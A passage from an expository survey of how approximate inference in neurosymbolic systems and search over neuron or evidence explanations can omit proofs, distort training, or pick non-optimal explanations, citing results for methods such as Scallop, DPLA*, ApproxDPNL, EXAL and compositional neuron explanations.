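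| Sort two digits | 55 | 80.4 | 91.6 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| Sort three digits | 220 | 70.3 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| Sort four digits | 715 | 68.7 | 87.9 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Three proofs out of as many as 670 were enough for the four-digit sums, but one was not. On that task, DeepProbLog took 24 hours to process 100 of the 15,000 training examples, while Scallop with k = 3 processed 75,000 within four hours. The paper also tested questions about photographs that require some general knowledge, such as that a giraffe is an animal. One such question had 2,619 proofs, and answering it with all of them took 14 minutes. With k = 3, Scallop generated 39 proofs and took half a second.

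More recent tests, by Valentin and colleagues in 2026, were less favourable. On sums of two-digit numbers, Scallop with top-k proofs averaged 82.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points between runs, compared with 91.0 percent and 1.2 points for DeepProbLog. The wide spread suggests that some of Scallop's runs failed badly. In identifying plants from their leaves, a task with at most 120 combinations of features, the top-k version did as well as Scallop's exact mode (77.1 and 76.9 percent) in a tenth of the time. But the group's own exact method reached 80.8 percent in about ten minutes, so there was little need to discard proofs. Valentin and colleagues also point out that k sets the number of proofs kept, not the size of the error, which depends on how much probability the discarded proofs had.

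All these figures measure answers, but one experiment in *Scallop* also bears on how much the discarded proofs matter to a trained system. *Scallop* trained a network on three-digit addition with k = 10 and tested it with k = 1, 3 and 5. As training went on, accuracy at these lower settings approached accuracy at k = 10. A confident network puts nearly all the probability on one reading of the images, so keeping only the best proof leaves little out. This is reassuring for typical inputs, but less so for a smudged digit that could be a 3 or a 5. In that case the discarded proofs hold a substantial share of the probability, and people are also more likely to dispute the decision.

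### Searching for the single best proof

Manhaeve and colleagues propose DPLA\*, named after the A\* search algorithm, which speeds up DeepProbLog by searching directly for the best proof. It can find the k best proofs, but they use it to find only one. The search keeps a list of partial proofs and scores each one by multiplying the probability of the facts used so far by an estimate for the rest of the proof. It always extends the partial proof with the highest score.

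If the estimate is never too low, the first complete proof to reach the top of the list is the most probable one. An estimate of 1 is never too low and makes the method equivalent to k-best, but the search may have to look at many partial proofs. The researchers preferred to assume that the remaining facts would be about as probable as those already in the proof, measured by their geometric mean. This was considerably faster when the network was still inaccurate.

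The prover can also miss the best proof. Suppose one proof uses a fact with probability 0.5 and then one with probability 0.99, while another uses two facts with probability 0.6 each. The search starts with the second proof because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, completes it, and stops with a probability of 0.36, although the first proof has a probability of 0.495.

Using a single proof assumes that only one is correct. If the images show a 4 and a 5, then 4 + 5 is the only correct proof that they add up to 9, and a perfect classifier would give every other proof a probability of zero. But in problems like the benefits example, the letter and the register can both be genuine evidence. Even a perfect network would then leave more than one good proof, and a prover that reported only one would leave out a real reason.

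### What truncation does to training

At the start of training, the network's probabilities are close to random, so the most probable proof is usually wrong. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI (2026)* argues more generally that approximate inference changes the signal the network learns from and may remove guarantees.

Take images of a 4 and a 5, with the label 9. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and an untrained network gives each pair a probability of about 0.01. Training usually increases the logarithm of the total probability. When proofs exclude each other, each one's share of the adjustment equals its share of the total:

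Pᵢ / (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₁₀).

Each pair therefore gets about a tenth of the adjustment. Wrong pairs get most of it, but they vary between examples. Other images of a 4 appear in sums with different totals, and only "4" fits all of them, so the correct reading gradually becomes the most probable.

If training uses only the best proof, the whole adjustment goes to making that proof more probable, even if it was only slightly ahead and is wrong. When it is wrong, similar images become more likely to be misread in the same way. Manhaeve and colleagues call the result a local optimum, a state of the network that small adjustments don't improve, although a much better one exists. Their results for adding two numbers show how often this matters. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs, with the standard deviation.

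| Method | One-digit numbers | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, all proofs | 97.2 ± 0.5 | 95.2 ± 1.7 | Too slow |
| DPLA\*, best proof only | 88.9 ± 14.8 | 83.6 ± 23.7 | 77.4 ± 33.3 |
| DPLA\*, first trained on 16 labelled digits | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 88.9 ± 1.6 |
| DPLA\* with exploration | 96.7 ± 0.2 | 93.4 ± 0.7 | Too slow |

The low averages for plain DPLA\* come from runs that never found a good solution. Sixteen labelled digits were enough to prevent this, because they made the correct proof more likely to rank highest from the start. Exploration also prevented it, by giving a bonus to readings that the search has rarely chosen so that an early favourite doesn't exclude the rest. However, exploration makes the search consider so many proofs early in training that it was too slow for three-digit numbers.

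Maene and colleagues measured the distortion more directly. They used cosine similarity to compare the gradients from exact and approximate inference. The gradient is the direction in which training changes the probabilities, and cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. On a set of logical rules for object detection in self-driving cars, keeping only the most probable solution gave a similarity of 0.61. K-optimal with 100 partial solutions reached only 0.69, while sampling 100 solutions in proportion to their probability gave 0.96.

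Maene and colleagues classify k-best and k-optimal as biased, meaning their estimates are wrong even on average, so repeating them doesn't cancel out the error. These scores are for untrained networks, whose probability is spread over many solutions. The problem becomes easier once one solution dominates, and the paper proves that even simple sampling can then estimate the gradient well. But for large problems, the network may need to predict almost every variable correctly before it reaches that stage. Truncation is therefore most harmful early in training, when the network is still learning to interpret its inputs.

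Another common way to save computation is to treat overlapping parts of the problem as if they were independent. For the benefits claim, this gives 1 − 0.46 × 0.55 × 0.56 = 0.858, which is slightly too high because two of the three proofs share a. In Maene and colleagues' test, a method of this kind scored 0.92, well above k-optimal. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) warns that the error from assuming independence can be arbitrarily large. Its method stores each rule as a compressed table of numbers, multiplies the tables, and compresses the result again, which preserves the connections between rules. Its probabilities were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods, and networks learned better on tasks where the rules interact closely. But the tables contain only approximate numbers, so they don't provide a list of proofs to show anyone.

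### Neural theorem provers

A neural theorem prover scores a query by its best proof. It represents every name and relation as a vector, a list of numbers that it learns from data. Two different words can match if their vectors are close, so a rule about "grandfatherOf" can also apply to "grandpaOf". The prover scores each proof by its weakest match.

The score therefore comes entirely from one proof, and showing that proof leaves nothing out of the calculation. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019) presents such proofs as explanations. The paper's prover gives the statement that Congo is part of Africa a score of 0.995, because its data include the fact that Africa has Congo as a part. As in the benefits example, this proof fully accounts for the answer but isn't necessary for it. The second-best proof, which relies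 on the fact that Congo is an instance of an African country, scores 0.787. It contributes nothing to the score of 0.995, but if the first fact were missing, the score would drop only to 0.787.

The original neural theorem prover compared each query with every fact and rule, which is impractical for databases with millions of facts. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) used approximate nearest-neighbour search to select only the closest facts. This search is fast because it examines a small part of the data, but it sometimes misses the closest match. If it missed the fact behind the 0.995 proof, the prover would report the 0.787 proof instead. That explanation would be faithful to what the prover did, but a full search would have given a different one.

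There is little evidence that this happens often. On UMLS, a medical dataset, the faster prover had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the original. This measure averages one divided by the position of the correct answer, so 1 is perfect. The 2018 paper suggests that missed facts may be the cause, but looking at ten facts instead of one made no noticeable difference, although it should have recovered some near misses. The figure of 0.88 is also doubtful. Minervini and colleagues reported in 2019 that a faulty evaluation had inflated the original prover's published results, and they put the corrected figure at 0.80. Their 2019 prover, which finds the closest facts with an exact search, scored 0.84. It still takes shortcuts, updating its search index only every ten training batches and using a rule of thumb to choose which rules to try.

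The evidence of harm is stronger for training on one proof. In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, De Jong and Sha (2019) generated artificial data from known rules so they could check whether a prover had learned them. Each training step changes only the weakest match in the best proof, so a wrong proof that happens to score highest at first keeps getting stronger.

The prover could predict facts well without having found the rules. It recovered about half of the true rules with one condition, such as "anyone who has a brother has a sibling", but only 2 to 4 percent of those with two conditions. Even with two conditions, it scored true facts higher than false ones between 81 and 89 percent of the time. More data improved the predictions much more than it improved rule recovery. With one-condition rules, when the data grew from 50 individuals to 800, the success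 rate at telling true and false facts apart rose from 80 to 96 percent, while the share of rules recovered rose from 42 to 46 percent.

A wrong rule then appears in the explanations. One rule that the 2018 prover learned from WordNet, a database of English words, is that X has Y as a part whenever Y is similar to X. The prover's confidence in it was 0.998, about the same as for the sensible rule that X is a type of Y if Y has X as an instance. *DeepProofLog* (2025) argues that its more recent system's decisions are fully interpretable because a proof expresses each one. A proof can show which facts and rules a system used, but not that they are true.

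De Jong and Sha found that keeping more proofs during training, including some that scored low at first, sharply improved the prover's ability to find the true rules. A developer can therefore train with many proofs and use fewer once the network is reliable, as the *Scallop* experiment did, but starting with few and adding more later is risky.

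## Can a prover report how much its explanation leaves out?

A prover can report how much probability its explanation leaves out. Some provers compute lower and upper bounds on the exact probability of an answer, and the gap between the bounds is the probability they have not accounted for. But the bounds can be enough to determine the answer when the prover has found only one of the reasons for it. The prover also doesn't check the neural network's interpretation of the inputs, so an explanation can cite things that aren't in the inputs even when the gap is zero.

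### Reasons for yes and reasons for no

Early approximate methods for ProbLog used the fact that any set of proofs gives a lower bound on the exact probability. But a user who has only a lower bound of 0.72 can't tell whether the exact value is 0.72 or close to 1. Renkens, Kimmig and colleagues (2014), in *Explanation-Based Approximate Weighted Model Counting for Probabilistic Logics*, obtain an upper bound by also searching for reasons why the answer might be no. If those reasons have a combined probability of 0.1, the probability of yes is at most 0.9.

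In the benefits example, the claimant's residence follows from a letter addressed to them (a, probability 0.9) that is about rent (b, 0.6) or mentions council tax (c, 0.5), or from the electoral register (d, 0.44). The claim fails if a and d are both false, which has probability 0.056, or if b, c and d are all false, which has probability 0.112. The probability that at least one of these happens is 0.1568, which is exactly 1 minus the probability that at least one of the three proofs holds. Reasons for no are also useful to an official because they list the combinations of errors that would defeat the claim.

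The method looks for the most probable new reason at each step, working on whichever bound moved more the last time. Renkens and colleagues tested it on 62 queries about university web pages and 500 about the effects of genes on one another, with limits of five and ten minutes per query. Exact inference solved 15 of the web queries and 258 of the gene queries, and the two bounds met for only 4 and 173 of these, respectively. On the queries that exact inference could not solve, the method narrowed most intervals enough to give a close approximation, but some stayed wide.

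### How ApproxDPNL works

In 2025, Valentin and colleagues objected that existing approximations for neurosymbolic systems had no guarantees. Their alternative, ApproxDPNL, is a version of their exact method, DPNL, that can stop early and still return bounds.

The method works with regions instead of proofs. A region fixes some facts as true or false and leaves the rest open. For example, "d false, a true" covers four cases, one for each combination of b and c. The method assumes the facts are independent, so a region's probability is the product of the probabilities of the values it fixes.

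A component called the oracle checks each region and returns one of three results: yes (every case in the region leads to the answer in question), no (no case does), or undecided. For rules without negation, the oracle can return yes if the facts already fixed as true are enough for a proof, and no if there is no proof even when all the open facts are true. Returning "undecided" too often only slows the search down, but every yes or no must be right, and the oracle must decide any case in which every fact is fixed.

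The search starts with a lower bound, low, of 0 and an upper bound, up, of 1. It adds the probability of each yes region to low and subtracts that of each no region from up. It splits each undecided region in two by fixing one more fact, or into more parts if the variable has more than two values, as a digit does. The regions never overlap, so their probabilities can be added, unlike those of proofs. The gap between low and up equals the unresolved probability, because that probability counts towards up but not towards low.

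The table shows a run on the benefits claim that considers d first, then a, b and c.

| Region | Probability | Result | Low | Up | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1 | Undecided | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d true | 0.44 | Yes | 0.44 | 1 | 0.56 |
| d false, a false | 0.056 | No | 0.44 | 0.944 | 0.504 |
| d false, a and b true | 0.3024 | Yes | 0.7424 | 0.944 | 0.2016 |
| d and b false, a and c true | 0.1008 | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.944 | 0.1008 |
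| d, b and c false, a true | 0.1008 | No | 0.8432 | 0.8432 | 0 |

A user can choose when the search stops. To get within ε of the exact probability, the search stops once up − low is at most 2ε and returns the midpoint. To get within a factor of 1 + ε, it stops once up is at most (1 + ε)² times low and returns the square root of low times up. It can also run until a time limit. The interval is valid whenever the search stops.

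The interval also bounds how much mass an explanation omits if it consists of the yes regions found so far. The omitted share is at most (up − low)/up, which a prover can report without knowing the exact answer. When low reaches 0.7424, this bound is 21 percent, while the true share is 12 percent.

### A certified answer with one reason

Once the search has resolved the region where d is true, low is 0.44. This exceeds the agency's threshold of 0.4, so the answer is certain to be yes, and the prover can stop. At that point the only fact it can report in support of the answer is the register entry. An official who found that the entry was a mistake would conclude that the claim fails, even though the letter alone gives 0.72.

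If the search had started with a and b, it would have found a yes region with probability 0.54 and stopped. The explanation would then have cited a letter about rent and not mentioned the register. Both answers are certified, but the two explanations have no facts in common. The order of the search therefore affects which reasons a reader sees. Valentin and colleagues point out that it affects how fast the bounds tighten but not whether they are valid.

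Running the search to the end solves this problem for rules without negation. If no fact can be dropped from a proof, the case in which only its facts are true must lie in some yes region, and the facts that region fixes as true must be exactly those of the proof. The finished search therefore contains every such proof, but finishing it means doing exact inference. ApproxDPNL returns only the two bounds, so a developer who wants to show reasons has to save the regions during the search.

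Certifying the answers to particular questions takes less computation. For example, an official can check whether the claim depends on the register by fixing d as false and running the search again. The region where a and b are true then has a probability of 0.54, which is enough to certify another yes. The claim therefore holds with or without the register entry, though the prover has still not examined c.

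### What the experiments measured

Valentin and colleagues trained networks to add handwritten numbers. The table compares exact inference with inference under a fixed tolerance ε and inference under a time limit.

| Method | Two-digit accuracy | Three-digit accuracy | Four-digit accuracy | Reasoning time per four-digit example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | 6.1 s |
| Tolerance ε | 90.6% | 87.3% | 82.2% | 0.67 s |
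| Time limit | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 0.27 s |

On eight-digit numbers, only the version with a time limit finished. It averaged 72.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across runs. A-NeSI, which gives no bounds, averaged about 70 percent, varied far less between runs, and was more than 50 times as fast at reasoning.

Another task was to decide whether a grid of digit images was a valid Sudoku. On 4×4 grids, the time-limited version reached 89.0 percent accuracy in about 5 minutes, compared with 91.2 percent in 45 minutes for exact inference. On 9×9 grids, exact inference ran out of time, and the time-limited version reached 75.7 percent. The limit can't be too tight, however, because accuracy on the 4×4 grids was no better than chance with 0.06 seconds per example but rose to 88 percent with 0.08 seconds.

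These experiments measured accuracy and time, and the network reached good accuracy when trained with surprisingly loose bounds on the probability. The tolerance was 0.5 for two-digit numbers and 0.4 for longer ones. These are presumably ratios, because an absolute tolerance of 0.5 would be met before the search began. If so, a tolerance of 0.4 allows the upper bound to be almost twice the lower one, and an explanation drawn from the resolved regions could leave out nearly half of the probability.

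### Networks that propose explanations

Other methods learn or sample explanations instead of searching for them systematically. They usually guarantee only that an explanation obeys the rules, not that it covers the alternatives.

*A-NeSI* trains its explanation network on artificial examples. For each example, it draws random probabilities for the facts, uses them to sample a set of facts, and applies the rules to compute the answer. The network picks its facts one at a time, and an optional pruner blocks any choice that would make the predicted answer impossible. If the predicted sum of two digits is 13, for example, the pruner blocks 0 to 3 as the first digit, and if the network then picks 5, the pruner leaves only 8 for the second.

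The pruner guarantees that the proposed digits add up to the predicted sum. But for a sum of 13, 4 + 9 is as valid as 5 + 8, and the network may not propose the more probable pair. Nothing indicates how many other valid pairs there are, either. The pruner can even make an explanation worse. Suppose the images show a 5 and an 8, the system recognises both, and the prediction network wrongly outputs 12. The pruner then rules out 5 + 8 and forces an explanation such as 5 + 7, which is logically valid but makes a fault in the prediction network look like a misread digit.

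How often this could happen depends on how reliable the prediction network is. *A-NeSI* compared the network's predictions with the results of applying the rules directly to the most probable digits. The two methods were almost equally accurate for numbers of up to four digits. For 15-digit numbers, the version with an explanation network was 61.8 percent accurate using the prediction network and 76.8 percent accurate using the rules, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 15 percent of the sums. The paper measured accuracy and speed, and left open whether the explanations are helpful.

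*EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (Verreet, De Smet and colleagues, 2024) presents EXAL, a method that samples explanations of the training labels. Here an explanation gives a value to every fact, and the sampler returns only explanations that satisfy the rules. EXAL then weights each explanation in proportion to the probability the network gives it, and trains the network on the weighted set.

The weights always add up to 1, however little the sample covers. Suppose two samples for the benefits claim both have a and b true and d false, and differ only in c. Each has a probability of 0.1512, so each gets a weight of one half, but together they account for only 0.3024 of the total 0.8432, or 36 percent. The unweighted total is more informative, and Verreet and colleagues prove that it is a lower bound on the exact probability. Sampling explanations of the opposite answer also gives an upper bound, so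 EXAL can report its coverage if a developer also draws this second set of samples.

EXAL can also steer the sampler away from assignments it has already tried, which tightens the bounds faster. But it measures diversity by counting different explanations, so the two samples above count as diverse even though neither would hold if the letter were for someone else.

On 15-digit sums, EXAL reached 73.3 percent in 199 minutes, while A-NeSI reached 75.9 percent in 1,980 minutes. EXAL did better than A-NeSI at finding the shortest path across a 30×30 map from the game Warcraft, scoring 80.9 percent to 17.1 percent. In this task, an explanation is a set of travel costs for the squares that makes the correct path the shortest. Verreet and colleagues note that the sampler is unlikely to find the true costs, but that similar ones are enough for training. But someone who wanted to know why the system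 chose a path would need the costs it actually used.

*DeepProofLog* trains a network to choose each step of a proof. Every step applies a rule or fact from the program, so any proof it completes is logically valid. Its probabilities describe how likely the prover is to take a certain route, whereas ProbLog's describe how likely the facts are to be true. If a claim has two proofs that both use only certain facts, each proof has a probability of 1 in ProbLog. In DeepProofLog, one might have 0.9 and the other 0.1, because the probabilities of all the routes can't add up to more than 1. Leaving out the second proof then seems to omit only a tenth of the total, even though that proof establishes the claim on its own.

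DeepProofLog can add up all the proofs exactly when there are few enough intermediate goals. The exact version was fast enough to train on sums of 500-digit numbers, but it got only 6 percent of them right. When there are too many intermediate goals, DeepProofLog learns from sampled proofs, with no bound on what the samples miss. The sampling version scored 76.9 percent on 15-digit numbers and zero on 100-digit numbers.

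The paper also tests the sampling version on predicting missing facts in databases and shows two of its proofs as examples. All the logic-based systems in that test started with scores from RotatE, a model that judges facts by comparing learned vectors, and learned to adjust them. On a dataset drawn from WordNet, RotatE alone had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.833, and DeepProofLog had 0.834. A valid proof may therefore explain little about why one candidate ranked above another, since much of the ranking probably came from RotatE.

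### When the proof is right about the wrong symbols

Even if inference were exact, a proof from any of these methods would show how the system combined its symbols, such as "this image is a 3", but not how the network arrived at them. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* describes such explanations as faithful only to the symbolic computation.

The symbols can be systematically wrong even when the answers are right. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. They give the example of a network that learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could learn the correct readings, or it could learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

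An exact prover would then give the answer 9 a probability of 1 if the network was certain of its readings. The interval would have zero width, and the only proof with any probability would be 3 + 6. The explanation would score perfectly on every measure of coverage, but a person looking at the images would see a 4 and a 5. The error shows up in the answers only when the digits appear in new combinations. Given a 4 and a 2, the network would read 3 and 4, and the system would answer 7 instead of 6.

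More data would expose this error, but some errors can't be exposed by any amount of data. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two makes the right decision in every possible training example, but when the car stops for a pedestrian, the network's explanation is a red light. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when pedestrians are in the road. Researchers have found such shortcuts in many test tasks, though Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common they are in real applications.

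The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols by hand, which also lets people check the network's readings. This can be expensive, and avoiding shortcuts without much labelling is still an open problem. Another approach is to train on several tasks that use the same symbols. If the network also had to get the products right, the wrong readings above would fail, because 3 × 6 is not 20. But it could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because addition and multiplication both ignore order.

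*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries. One source is constraints that fall into unconnected groups, as here, where nothing links 4 and 5 to 3 and 2. Adding the example 4 + 2 = 6 connects the groups, and then only the correct readings satisfy all the sums and products. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead change the system's design, encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix. They find that how a system connects its logic to the network strongly affects how well it avoids shortcuts.

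If the data can't distinguish two readings, the system should at least be uncertain between them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving every indistinguishable reading the same probability. Many networks can't do this, because they read each image independently. Suppose the label is a sum of 9, and the two possible readings are "4 and 5" and "5 and 4". If the network gives each image an even chance of being a 4 or a 5, it also gives a probability of one quarter each to two 4s and two 5s, which don't add up to 9. To fit the label, it has to put all its probability on one order, without any evidence for that order. ApproxDPNL also assumes independent readings, so it would certify whichever order the network favored.

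*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes two methods that try to restore the missing uncertainty. BEARS trains several networks and encourages them to read symbols differently, so that disagreement about a symbol shows it is uncertain. NeSy-DM uses a diffusion model, which builds up its readings in stages and can represent that one image is a 4 only if the other is a 5. The paper's own method adds background knowledge about how the symbols relate. It helps only when that knowledge resolves an ambiguity the labels leave open.

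All these remedies make it more likely that the network's label "red light" means a red light. To find out what in an image led the network to produce that label, researchers have to study the network itself, for instance by tracing a circuit.

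## How often does beam search miss the best explanation of a neuron?

On three image-recognition networks, beam search missed the best explanation for 9 to 39 percent of neurons. The explanations it returned instead scored almost as well, but most of them cited different concepts. Researchers can measure this because a recent search method finds the best explanation when explanations are logical formulas that describe when a single neuron fires.

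### Describing a neuron with a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, use images in which people have labelled the pixels that show each concept, such as water, a bed or the colour blue. They run the images through the network and mark where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 percent. They then look for the logical combination of concepts, or formula, whose pixels best match the marked ones. One neuron's formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so its strongest responses coincide with water that isn't blue.

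The score is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron fires on 1,000 pixels and a formula covers 500, with 300 in common, the score is 300/1,200, or 0.25. Longer formulas usually fit better. For one neuron, the best single concept, "bullring", scores 0.05, while a ten-concept formula scores 0.17 and shows that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. But long formulas are hard to read, and later studies often stop at three concepts.

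Broden, a standard collection of labelled images, has 1,198 concepts in the version used here. Even with a limit of three concepts per formula, the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT allow about 15 billion formulas, counting different orders separately. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) estimate that an exhaustive search would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

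With a beam size of 5, beam search scores every one-concept formula and keeps the best five. It extends each of these with every other concept and connective, keeps the best five results, and extends those once more. This requires about 54,000 scores per neuron, so the vast majority of formulas are never scored.

Beam search missed the best explanation of neuron 56 in a ResNet network. The optimal formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with a score of 0.0508, but beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with a score of 0.0451. It can reach the optimal formula only through "table OR chair". That pair can't have been among the five it kept, because the next step would then have found the optimal formula. The pair covers every table and chair in the images, including those in kitchens and offices, so it probably scores badly until "dining room" narrows it down.

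### A search that guarantees the optimum

La Rosa and Gilpin calculate upper and lower bounds on formulas' scores, which lets them avoid scoring most formulas. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels. Concept A covers 40 of them and 60 elsewhere, and concept B covers 30 of them and 50 elsewhere. "A OR B" then covers between 40 and 70 of the neuron's pixels, depending on how much A and B overlap, and between 60 and 110 others. Its score must be between 40/210 (0.19) and 70/160 (0.44).

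These ranges are wide, but only pixels with several labels need them. Many pixels have only one label, and the effect of each connective on those is known exactly. OR adds them, AND removes them, and AND NOT leaves them unchanged. For a formula that can still grow, the upper bound also includes the most that further concepts could add.

At each step, the search takes the formula with the highest upper bound. If that formula can be extended, the search generates every possible extension and calculates bounds for each; otherwise it computes the formula's exact score. Whenever a lower bound is the highest so far, the search discards every formula whose upper bound is below it. The search stops when no candidates are left.

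The search is guaranteed to find the optimum because it never discards a partial formula that leads to it. Any such formula has an upper bound at least as high as the optimal score, and no lower bound can exceed that score. For an average ResNet neuron with the Broden concepts, the search calculated bounds about 128 million times but had to compute exact scores for only 47 formulas.

The table gives average run times in seconds per neuron for ResNet on a single graphics card. Guided beam search uses estimates to skip candidates that can't enter the beam, so it returns the same formula as plain beam search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) introduced the earlier version.

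| Method | 25 concepts, no overlaps | 847 concepts, no overlaps | 1,198 concepts, many overlaps (Broden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal search | 0.08 | 91 | 5,768 |
| Plain beam search | 2.8 | 450 | 5,929 |
| Guided beam search (2023) | 10.4 | 38 | 102 |
| Guided beam search (2026) | 0.17 | 12 | 123 |

On Broden, the optimal search takes about as long as plain beam search, so anyone who has time to run plain beam search could find the best explanation instead. Guided beam search is around 50 times faster than either. It takes less than a day to explain the 512 neurons in ResNet's last convolutional layer, compared with about five weeks for each of the other two.

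### What beam search missed

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two kinds of search on three networks, using the Broden concepts, formulas of up to three concepts and a beam size of 5. The average scores cover only the neurons for which the two searches found different explanations.

| Network | Explanations not optimal | Average score, beam search | Average score, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
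| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

As with the diagnoses in Bayesian networks, a formula with a slightly lower value than the optimal one can have a very different structure. For ResNet's neuron 39, the optimal formula is "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool" (0.0466), but beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow" (0.0435). Someone who read the second formula would think neuron 39 was a bedroom neuron. Other differences are trivial. For neuron 45, both formulas describe houses and roofs and differ only in which kind of building they exclude.

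Depending on the network, 73 to 93 percent of the differing pairs used different concepts. Some of the rest used the same concepts with different connectives and scores. For example, "(table OR sink) AND white" scored 0.036, while "(white AND table) OR sink", which also covers sinks that aren't white, scored 0.040.

The remaining pairs have equal scores, so "not optimal" is a questionable label for the beam's version. These ties make up 17 percent of the differences for ResNet and 27 percent for DenseNet. Without them, the share of neurons for which beam search found a lower-scoring explanation falls to about 7 percent for ResNet, 23 percent for AlexNet and 28 percent for DenseNet.

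One of these ties shows that formulas with the same score can suggest different things about a neuron. Beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which makes no such exception. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so excluding dining rooms removes some flowers but no ball pits, and the two formulas cover exactly the same pixels.

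La Rosa and Gilpin consider the second formula correct because it applies the exception only to flowers, for which the dataset has examples. They attribute the first to beam search's inability to revise earlier choices. The second formula is less misleading, but it also makes an untested prediction that the neuron would fire at a ball pit in a dining room, and only a new image could settle which formula is right.

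The DenseNet figure also looks worse than it is. La Rosa and Gilpin treat a neuron as uninterpretable if its best score is below 0.04, and seven of their nine DenseNet examples fall below that line. When no formula fits a neuron well, it matters little which one fits best. The optimal search is also slowest on these neurons, because many formulas have similar scores and the bounds rule out few of them. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search on every neuron, then using the optimal search only on those that turn out to be interpretable.

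### What the best formula leaves out

The optimum is the best of a restricted set of formulas. Each concept can appear only once, and the search adds concepts one at a time, so it can't build a formula such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)" even if the length limit allows four concepts. The connectives also can't produce a formula that covers pixels without any label, and a formula can't name a concept that nobody labelled. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but it seems to detect vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.

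Even within these limits, the best formula explains little of what a neuron does. In tests by La Rosa and colleagues, beam-search formulas for ResNet covered on average only 15 percent of the area where a neuron fired strongly. For someone relying on the explanation, the missing 85 percent is a much larger omission than the gap between 0.073 and 0.077.

The formulas also leave out weaker activations, which the network uses too. Mu and Andreas judged that 31 percent of the neurons they inspected responded to unrelated concepts. When La Rosa and colleagues included all levels of activation, the figure rose to about 85 percent, although both figures depend on subjective judgements about which concepts are related.

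A high score doesn't show that the concept causes the neuron to fire, or that the neuron affects the network's answer. Mu and Andreas warn that a formula isn't causal proof, and that the network may still represent a concept missing from the formulas. They also tested a few neurons by editing images. The neuron for non-blue water contributes to the answer "swimming hole", and when they made the water in a picture blue, the network answered "grotto" instead. This result fits the formula, but a few hand-picked edits can't validate the formulas for a whole layer.

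### Evidence for a single decision

Beam search can also look for the evidence behind a single decision. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The model reads 24 hourly summaries of vital signs and laboratory results, along with passages from radiology reports. The search looks for a few hours and passages that would, on their own, lead the model to nearly the same prediction.

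Beam search starts with no evidence, adds one item at a time and keeps the eight best sets. A set scores higher if the model, given only that set, assigns a high probability to its original prediction, and if that probability is close to the one it assigned using all the data. Each item in the set lowers the score by 0.05. Suppose the model puts the risk of death at 86 percent from all the data and 80 percent from three items. The set scores 0.80 + 0.94 − 0.15 = 1.59. A fourth item that brings the risk to 84 percent raises the score to 1.62, but one that brings it only to 81 percent lowers the score to 1.56.

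With five items, the model ranked patients by risk almost as well as with all the data. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, fell from 0.806 to 0.800. The predicted probability differed from the original by 4 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the five items with the highest individual scores.

The researchers also compared beam search with an exhaustive search. On the hospital data, the AUROC differed by less than 0.001 for sets of one and three items. The one-item comparison is not very informative, because the first step of beam search already tries every candidate. On a dataset of software faults, beam search's AUROC was 0.007 lower. For sets of five or more items, an exhaustive search would have to test more than a million sets per patient, so nobody knows how close beam search comes to the exhaustive result at the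 size used for the main results. AUROC measures how well the sets predict outcomes, so two searches could have the same AUROC while selecting different evidence for the same patient.

These explanations are case B, since the model bases its predictions on all the data. Removing the five chosen items lowered the model's confidence in its original prediction by only 11 percentage points on average, which suggests that other items can often replace them. The model also always receives the latest chest X-ray findings and heart-trace measurements, but the search never lists these as evidence. The explanation could therefore list only one unremarkable hour of vital signs even if the X-ray findings determined the prediction.

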